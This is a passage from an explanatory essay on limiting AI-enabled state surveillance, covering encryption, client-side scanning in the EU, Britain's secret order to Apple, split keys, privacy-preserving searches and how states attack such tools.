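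The military can also switch suppliers if it dislikes a company's limits, whereas people under surveillance have no similar way to escape the military. A company's refusal is therefore much weaker than a true veto, which is a reason to worry less about the company's lack of democratic authority. This would change if one company's AI were so far ahead of its rivals' that the government could not do without it. Its refusal would then be a real veto, and the threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a government might try to compel the company to cooperate.

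Courts can reduce the cost of refusing a government demand, even if the refusal doesn't achieve its aim. Suppose a company loses $200 million by giving up a contract and another $2 billion if the government also drives away its other customers, for a total of $2.2 billion. If there is a 70 percent chance that a judge will quickly cancel the boycott, the expected cost falls to $800 million. Lin's judgment should lead other suppliers to raise their estimate of that chance, and the D.C. Circuit's should lead them to lower it. A company considering the same two limits has to weigh both rulings, and some will not wait to see which survives an appeal.

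The limits would be stronger if every supplier adopted them, but companies that agree with each other to refuse a customer may break competition law. Congress could avoid both this problem and the democratic objection by banning the two uses. An "all lawful uses" clause would then exclude them, whichever company the Pentagon chose.

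## Encryption, shared keys and tools in citizens' hands

Anthropic's refusal did little to limit the Pentagon because other suppliers had similar models. A messaging company that never holds its users' keys is harder to get around because it can't hand over readable messages even if it wants to. A government would have to make it change the app. Cryptography also lets several people share control of one key, and citizens can use their own AI to hide from officials or watch them.

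### How two phones agree on a key

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the key to it. It is hard to get the same key onto both devices when a government can copy everything sent between them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution in 1976.

Suppose Asha and Ben publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Asha secretly picks 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, which is 8. Ben secretly picks 15, does the same calculation and sends Asha 19. Asha then raises 19 to the power 6, and Ben raises 8 to the power 15. When they divide their results by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper knows 5, 23, 8 and 19 but neither secret. The eavesdropper could try every possibility with numbers this small, but would need a mathematical shortcut if they were hundreds of digits long,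 and the method is safe only as long as nobody has one.

Encryption thus gives each user a practical veto over outsiders reading their messages, which works without a court and even if the user never learns that somebody tried to read them. It also restores some of the expense that AI has removed from surveillance. If breaking into a phone costs $5,000, reading the messages of 30,000 protesters costs $150 million. If the messages were stored unencrypted on a company's server, a language model could read 100 short ones from each protester for about $90, at $1 per million tokens.

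### What encryption leaves exposed

Encryption hides what people write but not necessarily whom they write to. Police looking for organisers may only need to know that 200 people contacted the same phone the night before a march. Some services keep much less of this information than others. When a US grand jury demanded data from the makers of the messaging app Signal in 2016, they could supply only the date an account was created and the date it last connected.

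The phone is another weak point, because it has to decrypt messages to display them. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, could take over a phone without the owner tapping anything and read whatever the owner could.

Participants in an encrypted conversation can also expose it. In March 2025 senior US officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group to which one of them had mistakenly added the editor of The Atlantic. The encryption worked, but he could read the messages because he was in the group. If each member of a group has an independent 1 percent chance of being an informer, a group of 200 has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one. Encryption therefore protects a movement less well than it protects two friends, because a movement has more members and has to recruit strangers.

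### Britain's order to Apple

Many people also keep copies of their messages and photos in online storage, where the storage provider often holds the encryption key. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices. Apple stopped offering it to new users in Britain in February 2025, and Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) explains why the company could not give the reason until late 2026.

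On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to keep the ability to open iCloud accounts. Officials had refused to confirm or deny this for almost two years, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Privacy International, Liberty and two others filed a complaint in March 2025, which Privacy International describes in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. As of 21 November, users outside Britain could still turn the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

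Apple withdrew the protection and, as far as outsiders can tell, did not build the government a way into the protected accounts. British users lost a veto that had depended on a setting in one company's product. Most had no practical substitute, although anyone can still encrypt a file with free software before uploading it.

Other governments want similar powers. *Open letter from European civil society organisations on encryption and privacy threats* (Kolaja and Maheshwari, 2026) calls for pressure on Canada to drop mandates for surveillance capabilities from a bill that its Senate was considering in September.

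### Scanning before encryption

In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules against child sexual abuse, widely known as chat control, that could have forced services to scan encrypted messages. A service can't scan these messages in transit, so the app has to examine each picture on the phone before encrypting it, which is called client-side scanning. The app reduces the picture to a short fingerprint that barely changes if somebody crops or resizes it, and compares this with the fingerprints of known abuse images. If they match, it sends a report. The message is still encrypted, but the sender can no longer veto the inspection of its contents.

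False matches add up quickly. If Europeans send a billion pictures a day and the software wrongly flags one in a million, it will flag 1,000 innocent pictures a day. Software that tries to recognise new abuse images, which aren't on any list, makes more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would flag a million innocent pictures a day. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists in 34 countries had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), which argues that even the fingerprint methods are considerably less precise and secure than their makers originally claimed.

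A phone also can't check what image a fingerprint on the list represents. Whoever controls the list could add the fingerprint of a protest poster, and the same software would report everyone who shared the poster.

An interim EU regulation, in force since July 2026 and valid until 3 April 2028, allows companies to scan messages voluntarily, except those that are end-to-end encrypted. By November, negotiators had provisionally agreed to keep this exception in the permanent rules, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). On 1 December, a leaked document showed that Ireland, which chairs the talks among member states, wanted to drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warns that dropping it could permit scanning on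 phones.

The talks were due to end on 8 December, with the main points still open. The European Parliament insists that scanning be limited to particular suspects and require a judge's permission (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The member states and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Scanning would be voluntary for the company, but a user who objected to it could only stop using the app.

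### The police case for access

Police can search a home or open a parcel with a judge's approval, and the British government says "the online world is no different". Strong encryption shields serious crime. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network with about 60,000 users, many of them drug traffickers. By mid-2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests, and investigators had seized or frozen almost €900 million.

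Another reason child protection groups want scanning is that police often have no suspect until somebody finds an image. The children pictured cannot stop others from sharing the images. In Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026), a coalition of 247 organisations calls detection at scale "indispensable".

EncroChat also shows that police can sometimes read encrypted messages by attacking the phones, without weakening everybody else's encryption. This works better against a known gang than against an unknown abuser, so the argument for built-in police access is stronger for child abuse than for most organised crime. But a way in for the police can let others in too. In 2004 and 2005 intruders switched on interception software in Vodafone's Greek network and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Nobody has publicly established who listened to most of the calls.

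### A key that takes five people

Splitting the key is one way to make such access harder to abuse. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The holders each get one height of the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, so their shares are 10, 13 and 16. One holder knows only one point, and lines through it can cross the vertical axis anywhere, but two holders can draw the line and see that it crosses at 7. Requiring five holders takes a curve that five points determine, such as *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*² + *cx*³ + *dx*⁴, where *s* is the secret. Real systems choose the other coefficients at random and use remainders, as in the key exchange, so that four shares don't rule out any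 possible secret.

In the next table, nine people hold shares. Each independently has a 20 percent chance of being corrupt and, in a separate calculation, a 10 percent chance of having lost their share when the police make a proper request.

| Holders needed | Corrupt holders can open messages | A proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 86.6% | almost never |
| 3 of 9 | 26.2% | almost never |
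| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | almost never | 61.3% |

Requiring five of nine holders to agree cuts the risk of abuse from 20 percent with a single holder to about 2 percent, provided the holders are independent. If one authority appoints all nine and they do what it wants, the risk is back to 20 percent, or 100 percent if that authority is the one planning the abuse. With only four loyal appointees, a corrupt authority needs just one of the other five holders, so the risk is still about 13 percent if the authority has a 20 percent chance of being corrupt.

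Organisations already use split keys. Seven people around the world hold shares of a backup key for the internet's address system, and any five can help restore it. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research needed all three of its trustees to decrypt the votes in its election. One lost his key, so the association had to hold the election again.

Splitting a key among several holders protects it only until they combine their shares. If five holders rebuild the key to read one suspect's messages, whoever has the rebuilt key can read everybody's. In a safer design, each holder applies their share to one message at a time, so no one ever has the complete key. The holders can then refuse a second request even if they agreed to the first.

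### Searches that reveal only the matches

Police sometimes need records about many people to find one suspect. While investigating bank robberies in Arizona and Colorado, the FBI obtained more than 150,000 phone numbers from phone masts near several of the banks and looked for a phone that had been near more than one bank. In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum (2014) designed a way to run this kind of search without showing anyone innocent people's numbers.

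Several agencies, such as the police, a court and a legislative watchdog, each encrypt every phone number with their own key. The order in which they encrypt doesn't affect the result, so a number that appears in three lists produces the same scrambled value in all three. The agencies compare the scrambled values, count the matches and then jointly decrypt only those. Any agency that objects, or finds the count suspiciously high, can veto the search by withholding its key, and then nobody learns any numbers.

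The design protects bystanders but not people who repeatedly do something lawful. Suppose 30,000 people from a city of 3 million attend each of three marches. If people attended at random, only about three would be at all of them. A search for phones present at all three would therefore return almost only committed protesters. These are the people a government would most like to find, and they would be protected only if the agencies refused the search.

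Jonathan Frankle and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, proposed a system for overseeing secret surveillance orders, which in the United States can stay sealed for years. A judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger. Nobody can read the order from the commitment, but nobody can later swap the order for another without detection. The police and the phone company also post commitments, with mathematical proofs that, for instance, the request matched the order. Courts can add up their figures without revealing each court's numbers, so the public could learn how many orders judges had issued and how many people those orders covered.

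This wouldn't stop a bad order, and police who bypassed the courts would post nothing. But it would expose a judge who approved ten times as many orders as last year. Both teams built prototypes, but no police force or court is publicly known to use either system. The systems would limit the freedom of the same agencies that would have to adopt them.

### Privacy tools and personal AI

Citizens can adopt tools that run on their own devices without waiting for an agency. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) want machine-learning researchers to work on privacy, explanations of what AI systems do, and tools that confuse surveillance.

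One of the privacy methods they recommend is differential privacy. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they attended a march. Each person secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. If 10 percent attended, 30 percent will say yes, and the researcher can work back to the 10 percent. But only a quarter of the people who said yes were there. A yes is three times as likely from somebody who attended as from somebody who didn't, and differential privacy limits that ratio for every possible result. The method suits a health ministry that wants statistics, but police who want names have no reason to use it.

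Explanations of AI decisions likewise help mostly where a court can demand them. People can use tools that confuse cameras without anyone's permission, but these tools become less effective as recognition software improves. Fawkes, which University of Chicago researchers released in 2020, makes small changes to photos so that facial recognition learns the wrong features. Other researchers soon showed that newer recognition systems could defeat it. The police can run better software every year on photos that people have already posted and can no longer disguise better.

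Barez and colleagues also point out that people can now run capable AI models on their own computers. Such a model could help someone draft a lawsuit, check what their posts reveal or read a 300-page surveillance bill without a company keeping a record. This makes legal challenges cheaper, though a ministry can also use AI to answer them. The same privacy also helps anyone planning an attack, which is the danger at the centre of Bostrom's vulnerable world argument.

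In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to answer that danger without global surveillance. He proposed defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as secure software, vaccines and air filters. But many tools help both sides, including encryption, which protects a secret police force's plans as well as a dissident's.

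In 2025 Buterin also proposed an emergency control under which large AI computers would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, at least one of them with no military ties. Each signature would work for all the machines, so nobody could keep only their own running. Any one of the bodies could stop a state's AI by withholding its signature, but this would also stop everyone else's.

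### Watching the state in return

David Brin's *The Transparent Society* (1998) favors openness over concealment. Brin describes two cities with cameras on every street. Only the police can see the pictures in the first city, while any citizen can see them in the second, which also has cameras in police headquarters. Brin expects the cameras to come anyway and prefers the second city.

Citizens who watch officials can help hold them to account. In May 2020 Darnella Frazier, then 17, filmed a Minneapolis police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police first described the death as a medical incident, but a jury later convicted the officer of murder. The video mattered because it became a focal point for the millions who saw it, and because a prosecutor and a court were willing to act on it.

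AI can identify officials as well as protesters. In 2025 an activist in the Netherlands used it to reconstruct the faces of masked US immigration officers and search for their names online. However, a reconstructed face is partly a guess, so this method may expose the wrong person to threats.

Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal information doesn't produce equal power. If a police officer demands your identity card and you demand theirs, the officer can still arrest you. Brin's proposal therefore depends on institutions that can punish officials, and it would probably do more in the United States than in Russia.

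### Outlawing, compelling and breaking

A state can attack all these tools in three ways. The first is to outlaw them or press companies to remove them. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after the US attorney general demanded it. Russia blocked Signal in 2024. Determined users can often get around a block, but a movement loses the people who won't make the effort.

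Using a rare tool can also attract attention. Human Rights Watch found that police software in China's Xinjiang region flagged people for using WhatsApp or software that evades censorship. Suppose all 1,000 organisers in a population of 10 million use an encrypted app. If 1 percent of everyone else uses it too, about one user in 100 is an organiser. If 90 percent do, about one user in 9,000 is. People who send only everyday messages protect organisers by using the same app, so encryption that is on by default does more for dissidents than a better tool that only they install.

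The second way is to force a person to reveal the key. In Britain, someone who defies a formal order to do so can go to prison for two years, or five in national security and child abuse cases. Other states use torture. Messages that delete themselves leave less to reveal, and if a key is split into five shares, a person who holds only one can't open anything alone. It helps if the other holders live in countries the state can't reach.

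The third way is to break the algorithm, and AI has made this more likely. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in encryption algorithms that parts of the internet rely on. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing a program's code won't remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

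The companies told the US government first. This gave the government time to start protecting its networks, but it also meant the government knew of the weaknesses before the people who rely on the same cryptography to keep governments out. Publishing the details immediately would have revealed them to criminals and every other government. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, so a laboratory elsewhere could find them too, and it might tell only its own government.

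Shamir's method would remain secure after any such discovery, because four shares of a five-share secret contain no information about the secret for a faster algorithm to extract. The messages the key protects have no such guarantee. Segal and colleagues' search protocol would also be vulnerable, because it relies on the same kind of mathematical problem as Asha and Ben's key exchange.

Signal began adding a post-quantum encryption method to its older one in 2023, and Apple's iMessage did so in 2024, so an attacker has to break both. Messages sent earlier or through other apps may lack this protection. A government can record such messages in encrypted form and read them years later if it learns how to break the older method, even if the senders have since switched to a safer app.
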